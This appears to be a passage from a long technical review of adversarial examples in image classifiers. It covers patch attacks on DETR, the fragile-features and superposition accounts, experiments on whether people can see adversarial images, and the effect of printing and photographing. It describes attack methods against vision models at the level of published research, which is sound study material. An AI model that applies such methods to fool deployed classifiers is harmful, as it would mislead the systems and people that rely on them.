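Brown and colleagues had predicted that models that detect every object in a picture should label a toaster patch as a toaster and still detect the other objects as usual. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked such a model, DETR, which passes the features of a convolutional network to a transformer. They placed a patch near a corner of the picture, covering less than 0.64% of it, and tried to make the model miss objects. They scored the model by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds the right objects in the right places. They left out detections that lay mostly under the patch.

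For one version of DETR, the score on 100 photographs fell from 54.41 to 31.76 under an ordinary attack and to 2.07 under an attack with an attention term. A search that only redirected attention in the first transformer layer, without using the model's output, reduced the score to 2.05. Another version was harder to attack. Its score fell from 53.00 to 34.91 under the ordinary attack and to 29.52 under the attention-only search. With smaller patches, the attention-only search on that version had no advantage over the ordinary attack.

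These patches were designed to suppress other objects, so their effect does not refute the prediction about a toaster patch. But DETR has to list every object it detects, so objects do not compete for a single label, and a distant patch still made it miss most of the objects. Single-label training is therefore unlikely to be the only reason a patch can override an object elsewhere in the picture.

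## Why ordinary training produces these sensitivities

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for labelling its training images correctly. It doesn't test how the classifier responds to changes that never occur in those images, so the classifier can end up very sensitive to some of them. Researchers broadly agree on this, but disagree about whether the sensitivities come from real patterns in photographs, from the way a network stores what it has learned, or from having so many inputs and too few training images.

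### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, whether or not people can see it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial perturbations can work by changing such patterns.

Their definitions cover two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its average square is 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

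$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker can make to each image within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this test is fragile, or "non-robust" in the paper's terms.

Suppose two independent numbers, $u$ and $v$, describe each image. The number $u$ averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The number $v$ averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both numbers follow a bell curve, each alone gives the right label 84% of the time. The best combination, $u+10v$, is right 92% of the time, so training for accuracy gives $v$ ten times the weight of $u$.

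An attacker who can change either number by 0.2 can move the average $v$ from 0.1 to −0.1, where it points to the wrong class. The same change only moves the average $u$ from 1 to 0.8. By the definitions above, $u$ is robust and $v$ is fragile. Using $v$ also brings the boundary much closer, since the average image is 0.2 away instead of 1.

In boundary tilting, a classifier could put a large weight on a direction that carried no information about the class. Here $v$ is as informative as $u$, and its weight is exactly right given the statistics.

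### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which almost every label looks wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original images.
2. Give each training image a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
3. Use projected gradient descent to change the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
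4. Store the altered image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on the altered images, and test it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

For CIFAR-10, the perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, that is about two of the 255 steps per value, so a picture labelled "frog" might still plainly show a dog. The team repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "insect".

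| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, guessing would be right 10% of the time. With random targets, the visible object is unrelated to the label, so the new network must have learned from something the perturbations added. The third row is a harder test because every dog in that training set is labeled "frog". A network that relied on the visible animal would learn to classify dogs as frogs and get nearly every normal test image wrong, but the actual network got 43.7% right.

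Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in normal images of the target class. This would explain transfer, since separately trained networks can learn the same patterns. The team also trained five network designs on the images with next-class labels. Perturbations computed on the original ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

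In a companion experiment, the team tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training images. They started from a randomly chosen image and changed it until its final internal features matched those of a labelled training image. For one training set they took the features from an ordinary network, and for another from a network trained on attacked images, which should rely less on fragile patterns. They then trained new networks in the ordinary way and attacked them with perturbations of length 0.25:

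| Training images | Unaltered test images | Attacked test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% |
| Rebuilt from an attack-trained network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% |

Changing only the images therefore made ordinarily trained models much more resistant to attack. But training directly on attacked images still worked far better, giving 82.48% accuracy under the same attack, so the rebuilt images preserved only part of the protection.

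### Leaks and genuine bugs

A perturbation towards "cat" might contain a faint but recognisable trace of a cat. With random labels, such traces would be the only visible clue to the label, and a network could learn from them without using any fragile pattern. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target experiment. These traces explain the next-class result less well, because there the visible object is a much stronger clue, and relying on it would lead to wrong answers.

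Other perturbations seem to contain nothing worth learning. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that do not transfer to other networks and do not help a new network learn to classify normal images. The search minimises two losses at once, so that the network under attack predicts the target label while a group of similar networks still predicts the original one.

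*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary perturbations gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with next-class targets, roughly in line with the original result. Training on the non-transferring perturbations gave 11.3% and 7.8%, close to chance. Both findings therefore hold up. Some perturbations change patterns that predict the label, while others exploit an accident of one network's weights, which the paper calls an adversarial bug.

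Nakkiran's search specifically looks for bugs, so its success doesn't show how often an ordinary attack finds one. To estimate that, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks identical to the one under attack except for their random starting weights. They measured how much a perturbation changed the four networks' average output, as a share of the typical difference between normal images of the two classes. A value near zero means that the other networks hardly noticed the change. The table shows the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10:

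| Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network were close to pure bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none were at a budget of 8/255. The cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect the two types to lie on a continuum.

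Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It removed many of the bugs but did not make the useful patterns harder to change. The perturbation needed to change them had an average Euclidean length of 0.38 with both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 for a network trained on attacked images. This suggests that the two weaknesses are separate, since sharpness-aware training reduced only one of them.

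Bugs, the perturbations that do not transfer, are also easily disrupted by small changes to the image. When the team applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to attacked images, ordinary perturbations still produced the target label 95.1% of the time. Bugs did so only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of the images containing them returned to their original label. Karmon and colleagues' single-image patches, which failed after a shift of one pixel, may be similar to bugs, but nobody in these studies tested patches.

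### Whether fragile patterns are real features

People see only noise in most fragile patterns, and in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether these patterns should be called "features". They reasoned that a truly useful pattern should also help a network that learns without labels. They took images rebuilt from the features of a supervised network (one trained on labelled images) and used them to train new networks by four methods: ordinary supervised training, matching altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden parts, and removing added noise. They then trained a single linear layer on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images.

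On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for the fragile patterns and 0.791 for the robust ones. The difference was greater on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and where fragile patterns kept 64.5% of the original accuracy under supervised training but 7.4% under the matching method. Perturbations transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

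Li and colleagues also extracted patterns from the other three kinds of network, because patterns from a supervised network might favor supervised training. These patterns did not carry over to other training methods either. The researchers describe fragile patterns as shortcuts specific to a training method.

That result narrows the claim by Ilyas and colleagues more than it refutes it. Their definition only requires a pattern to predict the label, and a method trained without labels is unlikely to preserve a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. But the result does undermine the idea that any good learner would find the same fragile patterns in a set of photographs.

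Training on the rebuilt "robust" images also protects a network less than the first results suggested. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained on them classified 42.2% of test images correctly when each pixel value could change by up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. A network trained directly on attacked images classified 61.6% correctly at 8/255. When the team rebuilt the images again using the new network's features, the results still resembled the starting images and showed little visible sign of the target class. Crawford and colleagues concluded that the network had learned fragile patterns through ordinary training, even from the supposedly robust images.

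Some fragile patterns may involve texture. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) argued that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. Ilyas and colleagues report that Geirhos's group made a version of ImageNet without texture information and found that it improved resistance to certain kinds of image corruption. Reliance on texture would also fit Karmon and colleagues' guess about why their "baseball" patch worked so well. However, a network that resists corruption may not resist an attacker. Textures can also be plainly visible, so reliance on them doesn't by itself explain perturbations that look like noise.

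### Three features in two dimensions

Another explanation concerns how the network represents features, which are properties such as "has fur". Each feature is represented as a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. A layer with two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can store three features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, the network also detects a little of the others.

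Suppose a layer stores evidence for three classes along the directions

$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=(0,1),\qquad v_3=(0.6,-0.8)$$

If the amounts of evidence are $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the layer holds $h=a_1v_1+a_2v_2+a_3v_3$. The network reads the score of each class as the dot product of $h$ with that class's direction:

$$z_1=a_1+0.6a_3,\qquad z_2=a_2-0.8a_3,\qquad z_3=0.6a_1-0.8a_2+a_3$$

The correct label is the class with the most evidence. If an image contains evidence for only one class, the network always gets it right. Mixtures can go wrong:

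| Image | Evidence for classes 1, 2, 3 | Scores | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 0.40, 0.60, −0.24 | 2 |
| Some evidence for class 3 added | 0.40, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.52, 0.44, −0.04 | 1 |
| All three changed slightly | 0.46, 0.54, 0.08 | 0.51, 0.48, −0.08 | 1 |

Class 2 still has the most evidence in every row, but adding evidence for class 3 has changed the label to class 1. In the last row, the attacker spreads the change over all three features, and a Euclidean length of 0.12 is enough to change the label. If the three directions were at right angles, the shortest change that could alter the label would have a length of 0.14, and the evidence for the two classes would then be equal.

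The attacker can best raise the score of class 1 over class 2 by changing each feature $i$ in proportion to $v_i\cdot(v_1-v_2)$, which gives relative changes of 1, −1 and 1.4. The largest change is to feature 3, whose class is neither the source nor the target.

Overlap does not always cause such errors. If the three directions were spaced evenly, 120 degrees apart, each score would be $1.5a_i$ minus half the total evidence. The class with the most evidence would always have the highest score, despite the interference. The errors therefore depend on how the directions overlap as well as on how many features share the space.

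### What the superposition experiments show

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on a task much like the one above in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026; first published in 2025 under another title). A small linear network received evidence for several classes, compressed it into fewer dimensions and named the class with the most evidence. They derived the best attack from the geometry of the compressed representation and compared it with the attack that projected gradient descent found. The two attacks pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random directions, the similarity was zero.

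When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks failed to produce a single adversarial example, so superposition caused all of the vulnerability in this task. But the correct rule here is a simple sum that a network with enough dimensions can compute exactly, and no one knows whether recognising submarines has such a rule.

The team also varied which classes tended to appear together in the training data. When the classes were independent, networks that started from different random weights arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred between them 5% of the time. When classes appeared in pairs, the rate was 33%. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, the networks' feature arrangements were nearly the same, and the rate rose to 98%.

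Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the last layer of vision transformers. For each successful attack, they measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted the attack's effect on classes other than the source and target. The correlation was 0.89 when the inserted layer had 2 dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and 0.16 when it had 10.

Part of that correlation follows from the arithmetic. The last layer computes every logit from the same few numbers, so any shift from one class towards another must also move the classes whose directions overlap. In two dimensions, an attack can hardly avoid this. The low figure for 10 dimensions is perhaps more informative, because those attacks also succeeded, even though interference between classes in the last layer explains little of what they did.

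Even without an explicit narrow layer, weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, can make a wide network use only a few of its dimensions. In networks without this layer, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

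Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, the storing of more features than a network has dimensions, could be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. They studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They could not set the amount of superposition directly, so they varied how often each feature occurred, from always to one time in ten. Networks store more features when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where networks stored features in opposite pairs.

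Making features rarer changes both the data and the way the network stores them, so this test does not separate the two effects. Gorton and Lewis reply that having fewer active features should, if anything, make an attack harder. They also trained networks on attacked inputs without changing how often features occurred, and these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. Some were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, which fits the point that the arrangement of the overlaps matters.

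In a real classifier, Gorton and Lewis tested only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They took versions of ResNet-18, some of them trained on attacked ImageNet photographs, and fitted a sparse autoencoder to each. This second network is trained to rebuild the classifier's internal numbers from a few active features at a time. With the same number of active features, the autoencoder's error was lower for more robust classifiers. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they know of no other explanation.

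Under the fragile-feature account, if training on attacked images makes a network drop its fragile patterns, the autoencoder has fewer features to represent, whether or not those features overlap. The paper also lists 2,048 dimensions for the network's final stage, although ResNet-18 has 512 there.

Another measurement fits the idea that attacks push many features at once. In the last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 for normal images to 351 under projected gradient descent. The single-step attack raised it only to 128. Neither result shows that reducing superposition in a real classifier would make it more robust, because the researchers could not control a real network's superposition without also changing its shape or training.

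### Directions in which images barely vary

Superposition concerns the network, but the images have a geometry of their own. Ilyas and colleagues proved a theorem about it for a simple model. The two classes are equally common, and an image $x$ of class $y$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the same for both classes. The classifier has learned $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ exactly. Its loss for an image is

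$$\ell(x)=(x-y\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-y\mu)$$

which is twice the negative log-likelihood, leaving out a constant. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to maximise $\ell(x+\delta)-C\|\delta\|_2^2$. The constant $C$ sets the price of a change and must exceed $1/s_{\min}$, where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest variance in any direction. If $s_1,\dots,s_d$ are the variances along the principal directions of the data, the attack raises the average loss by

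$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\left(\frac{Cs_i}{Cs_i-1}\right)^2-1\right]$$

For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when all the variances are equal. The printed theorem penalises the length of the change rather than its square, but that must be a slip, because the loss grows with the square of the change and would outgrow any such penalty.

With two directions, $C=10$ and a total variance of 2, variances of 1 and 1 give an increase of 0.47, variances of 1.8 and 0.2 give 3.12, and variances of 1.88 and 0.12 give 35.1. Nearly all of the increase comes from the direction in which images vary least.

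The theorem measures how unusual an attacked image looks for its class, not how often the label changes. The example with $u$ and $v$ connects the two, since the best classifier there gave the low-variance number $v$ ten times the weight of $u$. Real photographs are not Gaussian, so the theorem can only illustrate the mechanism. Ilyas and colleagues also showed that in this model, training on attacked images makes the classifier treat the low-variance directions as if they varied more, and so give them less weight.

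### Many inputs and few training images

Some researchers have argued that high dimension alone makes adversarial examples unavoidable. If images consisted of 268,203 independent Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier were wrong about 1% of them, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least 95% of all images would lie within a distance of 4 of a misclassified one, however the errors were arranged. That distance is very short compared with the distance between two random images, which is typically about 730.

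The assumption about images is weak, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values and photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Ilyas and colleagues objected that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections, so such barriers cannot fully explain what happens in practice.

A related argument is that learning a robust classifier can take more training images than learning an accurate one. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) described a model in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number of examples needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

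Suppose, for example, that each of 10,000 pixel values averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier trained on a single image of the first class uses that image's pixel values as its weights. For a new image of the same class, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the label is almost always right.

Most of each weight is chance variation copied from the training image. On a normal new image, the effects of these chance parts largely cancel, but an attacker can make them all add up in the same direction. Changing every value in the image by 0.5, a tenth of its natural variation, lowers the score by about 20,000 and reverses the label. If the classifier averages 100 training images instead, the chance part of each weight shrinks from 5 to 0.5. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,000, and the label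 stays correct.

On its own, this account doesn't easily explain why attacks transfer between classifiers. The first attack would lower the score of a classifier trained on a different single image by only about 800, because most of what it exploits is chance. The account also can't explain why a network can learn about normal frogs from perturbed dogs. But it is compatible with fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a robust classifier should need more training images, because giving up fragile patterns discards some of the information in each one.

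### How the accounts fit together

| Account | Transfer between networks | Why perturbations look like noise | What the classifier over-weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile features | Common if networks learn the same patterns | The patterns predict the label but mean nothing to people | Directions of change |
| Bugs of one network | Rare | They fit accidents of that network's weights | Directions of change, differing from network to network |
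| Superposition | Common if networks arrange their features alike | Many unrelated features change slightly at once | Internal features |
| Low-variance directions | Common if networks learn from similar data | Natural images hardly vary in these directions | Directions of change |
| High dimension alone | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Nothing in particular |
| Too few training images | Rare if the training images differ | The weights contain noise from the training images | Many inputs, each by a chance amount |

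Fragile features and low-variance directions are largely the same idea, described first in terms of prediction and then in terms of geometry. The results with different budgets suggest that bugs can exist alongside them. Applying these accounts to the submarine is an extrapolation, because none of them implies that a few particular pixels have most of the influence on the output, and the experiments did not use patches.

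"Over-weighting" is a debatable word for a model's reliance on fragile features. If a faint pattern predicts the label, a large weight on it is statistically justified as long as nobody attacks the model. Ilyas and colleagues treat adversarial vulnerability as a human-centred phenomenon because, in their view, the weight is excessive only by the human standard that such a small change should not affect the label.

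Superposition and fragile features are harder to tell apart as explanations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features, which would explain why a network can learn from images that look mislabelled. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the label. For Ilyas and colleagues, fragility depends on the pattern in the images and on what the attacker is allowed to change. Changing how a full-sized classifier stores its features, while keeping the images and ordinary accuracy the same, would help decide between these views.

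## Whether people can see what the classifier reports

Faint perturbations usually look like noise to people, but many of the LaVAN patches made to work on many photographs looked like small pictures of the target class. If people can see a milk can in such a patch, the classifier has detected something that is really there, but wrongly gives this small detail more weight than the subway train beside it. If people can't see one, the label depends on patterns that are meaningless to them.

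### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. In most of the experiments, participants guessed the machine's answer, often by choosing between the network's label and one wrong alternative, called a foil. They could not answer "neither", so a person who saw nothing helpful would be right half the time.

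Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 200 in most experiments and 400 in the last. They excluded people who did not finish or whose median response time was under a second.

The first experiments used 48 "fooling images", abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to get confident labels from AlexNet. One was a round golden blob that AlexNet classified as a bagel. Later experiments used altered handwritten digits, photographs with LaVAN patches, computer models of objects with misleading surface textures, and images resembling television static.

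Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than guessing would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often participants agreed with it on average. The table shows both measures:

| Experiment and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
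|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fooling images, network's label or a random foil | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 2: fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 3a: fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b: fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 4: static, find the image that matches a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 5: altered digits, nine possible wrong digits | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
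| 6: LaVAN patches, network's label or a random foil | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 7: textured objects, network's label or a random foil | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures can give very different impressions. In Experiment 3, a participant who chose the network's label for only two of the 48 images counted as above chance. None of the 335 participants in the two versions of that experiment agreed with the network on half of the images or more. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that blindfolded participants would score about 45% on the first measure. The reported 88% and 90% are well above that, so weak agreement was widespread.

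Another reason to doubt the digit result is that participants tended to answer "8" whatever the network's label was, according to a blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019).

### The LaVAN patches

Experiment 6 is the most relevant to the submarine. It used 22 photographs with a patch in the bottom right corner, all of which Inception v3 assigned to the target class with more than 75% confidence. Participants saw each photograph with two labels, the network's label for that photograph and its label for another picture in the set. Each label came with five ImageNet photographs of its class. For a subway train that the network had labelled "milk can", a participant might see five milk cans beside one label and five jaguars beside the other.

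The 195 participants who remained after exclusions chose the network's label 73.5% of the time, or for about 16 of the 22 pictures, where guessing would give 11. For every picture, they chose the network's label more often than the foil. The table by Dujmović and colleagues converts the 73.5% to 7.3 out of 10 images, which can't be right for a set of 22.

If a participant either recognises the target class in the patch or guesses at random between the two labels, recognising it in 47% of the pictures would give a score of 73.5%. This simple model leaves out partial clues, such as a colour that suits one label better than the other.

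The submarine patch was almost certainly not among the 22 pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could find a bonnet in it. The paper names only a few of the pictures, but it says that people may have difficulty with patches whose pixel values lie outside the range of real images. The submarine patch was of this kind. In the preprint, Zhou and Firestone (2018) place such patches in "other work by Karmon et al.", which suggests that their own set contained none. Karmon and colleagues also fitted the submarine patch to a single photograph, so it didn't have to look much like a bonnet.

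The blog post describes the result of Experiment 6 as solid but not surprising, because some patches contain small images that look just like the target class. One shows a rock beauty, a kind of fish, and another a milk can. With a random foil, even a rough likeness can make the choice easy.

This is a serious objection if the aim is to show that people share a network's strange mistakes, but it also helps explain those mistakes. A patch that contains a tiny milk can provides some real evidence for "milk can", and people can use that evidence when asked. The classifier goes wrong by giving that evidence enough weight to determine the label for a picture of a subway train. Such a patch fits the idea of over-weighting better than a patch of meaningless noise would.

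### Resembling a milk can and being one

Participants in Experiment 6 who recognized the subway train could not say so, because they had to choose between "milk can" and "jaguar". They could therefore have agreed with the network while seeing the true object every time. Participants in Experiment 3b were asked "What is this?", but they were shown abstract patterns that contained no real object and had to choose from a fixed list of 48 labels.

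Zhou and Firestone acknowledged much of this. They thought it unlikely that participants spontaneously recognised most of the images, or could easily have named the target classes without some idea of the options. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, but an ImageNet classifier can only rank its thousand classes. In their view, the network and the participants were both choosing the most suitable label available. That comparison works better for a golden blob than for a subway train, because the classifier has a suitable label for the train.

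Dujmović and colleagues tested how much people's agreement with the network depends on the foils, the alternative labels shown alongside the network's. They showed participants ten of the fooling images, each with the network's label and three foils, so guessing would match the network 25% of the time. When the foils were drawn at random from the original set, participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the researchers chose foils that shared visible features with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%. One image, which the network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve, and its foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The orange curve is enough to rule out most random labels, but not to identify a volcano. The network had chosen its label from 1,000 options with more than 99% confidence.

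The team also generated new static-like images to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18. Participants matched these to the target classes no better than chance overall, and no single image was matched significantly above chance. Another experiment used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks classified in the same way. Participants agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were carefully chosen. People may therefore not choose the networks' label even when the networks agree with each other.

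### The published reply

The journal *eLife* published the paper with its peer reviews and the responses of Dujmović and colleagues. Firestone was one of the three reviewers, and the longest review appears to be his. In it, the reviewer argues that the original study was meant to refute a specific claim by Nguyen and colleagues (2015), that the fooling images they had created were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Many people agreeing slightly with the network is enough to refute that claim, just as a diet can't be totally ineffective if 95% of the people on it lose some weight, even if most of them lose very little.

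The reviewer also objected to the carefully chosen foils. The researchers had picked labels by eye to suit the images, so other people unsurprisingly found those labels suitable too. The original study did not claim that people would rank the network's label first among a thousand.

Dujmović and colleagues replied that the original paper had claimed more than that, describing human and machine classification as "robustly related" and one result as "surprisingly universal agreement". They accepted that agreement was above chance in many cases, but attributed it to superficial features such as colour, to the choice of labels, and to images that looked like the target class.

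The evidence supports both the reviewer's point that some of the images are not meaningless to people and Dujmović and colleagues' point that agreement is modest and depends on the foils. None of their new experiments used patches on photographs, so the results do little to challenge the 73.5% in Experiment 6. A stricter test of the patches would offer "milk can" alongside other metal containers, and a separate group could name everything they saw in the picture.

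Forced choices can reveal abilities that free descriptions miss. Lepori and Firestone recommend such "sensitive tests" for comparing people and machines. They base this recommendation on experiments with adversarial speech, including recordings that earlier researchers had called unintelligible to human listeners.

Zhou and Firestone also conjectured that adversarial images will tend to look to people like their target classes if the attack produces visible noise, works robustly and transfers to other systems, and if the system under attack recognises objects about as well as people do. The toaster sticker fits this conjecture, since they thought it looked quite like a toaster. The conjecture does not cover the submarine patch, because the patch worked only in one exact position.

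### Perturbations too faint to recognise

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in the altered panda, even when offered the label. They suggested that this may reflect the limits of human eyesight rather than how people recognise objects. A network receives exact pixel values, whereas a person sees only what the screen can display and the eye can detect. Some changes are too small to alter the displayed picture.

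Dujmović and colleagues did not accept poor eyesight as the main explanation, because the same algorithm had produced some images that people could match to their labels and others that they could not. Other attacks change an object's colour or pose. People can easily see these changes and still recognise the object.

Elsayed and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce the difference between human and network vision. They added a stage that imitates early human vision to several networks and used these networks to compute perturbations. They then showed participants the pictures for about 63 milliseconds and had them choose quickly between two classes. With so little time, people make some mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a weak influence can show up in their answers. According to Dujmović and colleagues, participants were slightly more likely to call a cat a dog when the perturbation pushed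 the picture towards "dog", and their accuracy fell by less than 10%.

The result from Elsayed and colleagues shows that some perturbations computed on networks can also affect people. But they designed their perturbations with human vision in mind, so the result may not hold for ordinary ones. People also made these errors after seeing an image only briefly, and they might answer differently with more time to look.

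Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, looked for an influence on people by showing them pairs of pictures perturbed towards different classes. According to a summary by Google DeepMind (2024), where several members of the team worked, the perturbations in one pair changed pixel values by at most 16 of the 255 steps and made a network label one picture "chair" and the other "sheep". Participants who were asked "Which is more sheep-like?" still saw the original objects clearly, but they reliably picked the picture perturbed towards the class in the question more than half the time.

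A person comparing two pictures of a vase, for example, must choose which is more like a sheep, even if neither looks like one. A slight preference shows that the perturbation carries some information that human vision responds to, but not that anyone saw a sheep. People and networks may therefore differ partly in degree. Both may respond to some of the same faint patterns, but these patterns determine only the network's label.

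### Classifiers that resist faint perturbations

If classifiers differed from people only in their sensitivity to faint patterns, classifiers that resist such changes should agree well with people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four ImageNet classifiers trained on attacked images. They searched for a single picture that two classifiers would assign to different target classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, rather than the pixels directly, so the results contained object-like forms and not just noise.

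The search produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty participants chose between the two target classes, with ten people judging each picture. On the pictures made to target it, each classifier's answers matched the participants' answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures that all ten people classified the same way, the classifiers' answers matched theirs only about half the time.

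The figures near 50% are partly a result of the design. The two classifiers behind each picture always disagree, so every human choice matches exactly one of them, and the four scores have to average about 50%. One classifier could still have matched people much better than the others. In a simulation where people interpreted the pictures as one classifier did, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four real classifiers had such a lead.

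A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The comparison still favours people, because the search looked for pictures that divide classifiers, not people. Reznik and colleagues note that individual people may also have blind spots, which are hard to find because researchers can't easily run such a search on a person.

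Among the 17 classifiers, those with higher accuracy under attack did not match people's judgments significantly better. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. But the overall difference between the classifiers and people suggests that a classifier can learn to ignore faint changes and still distinguish a lion from a race car differently than people do.

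## Whether such images fool cameras and current models

In most of the experiments so far, the network received the exact pixel values the attacker computed. A classifier connected to a camera receives a photograph instead, and every step between the attacker's file and that photograph can weaken the perturbation. An attacker who uploads a file to an online model avoids most of these steps, but usually cannot access the model's gradients.

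### From a file to a photograph

Rounding causes the first loss of detail in the perturbation, because image files store only whole numbers. If an attacker raises a value from 100 to 100.4, the file still holds 100. A printer can reproduce only some colours, and not exactly. The camera's lens then blurs neighbouring points together, its sensor adds noise, and the lighting changes the brightness and tint of the whole pattern.

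Angle and distance also change how the pattern appears in a photograph. It looks narrower from the side. At twice the distance, four pixels of the pattern fall on roughly one pixel of the photograph, and if two were raised by ε and two lowered by ε, the changes cancel. Many cameras also save photographs as JPEG files, which save space by storing fine detail less precisely.

No printer or camera could reproduce the patch that turned the submarine into a bonnet, because Karmon and colleagues had not limited its values to the range between black and white. Ink can't be darker than black, and a camera can't record anything as brighter than white. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore list printable colours among the conditions a physical attack must meet.

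### Printed photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested how many perturbations still fool a classifier when photographed. They printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone in normal indoor light, and classified the cropped pictures with Inception v3. They had computed the perturbations on the same network, without designing them to withstand printing.

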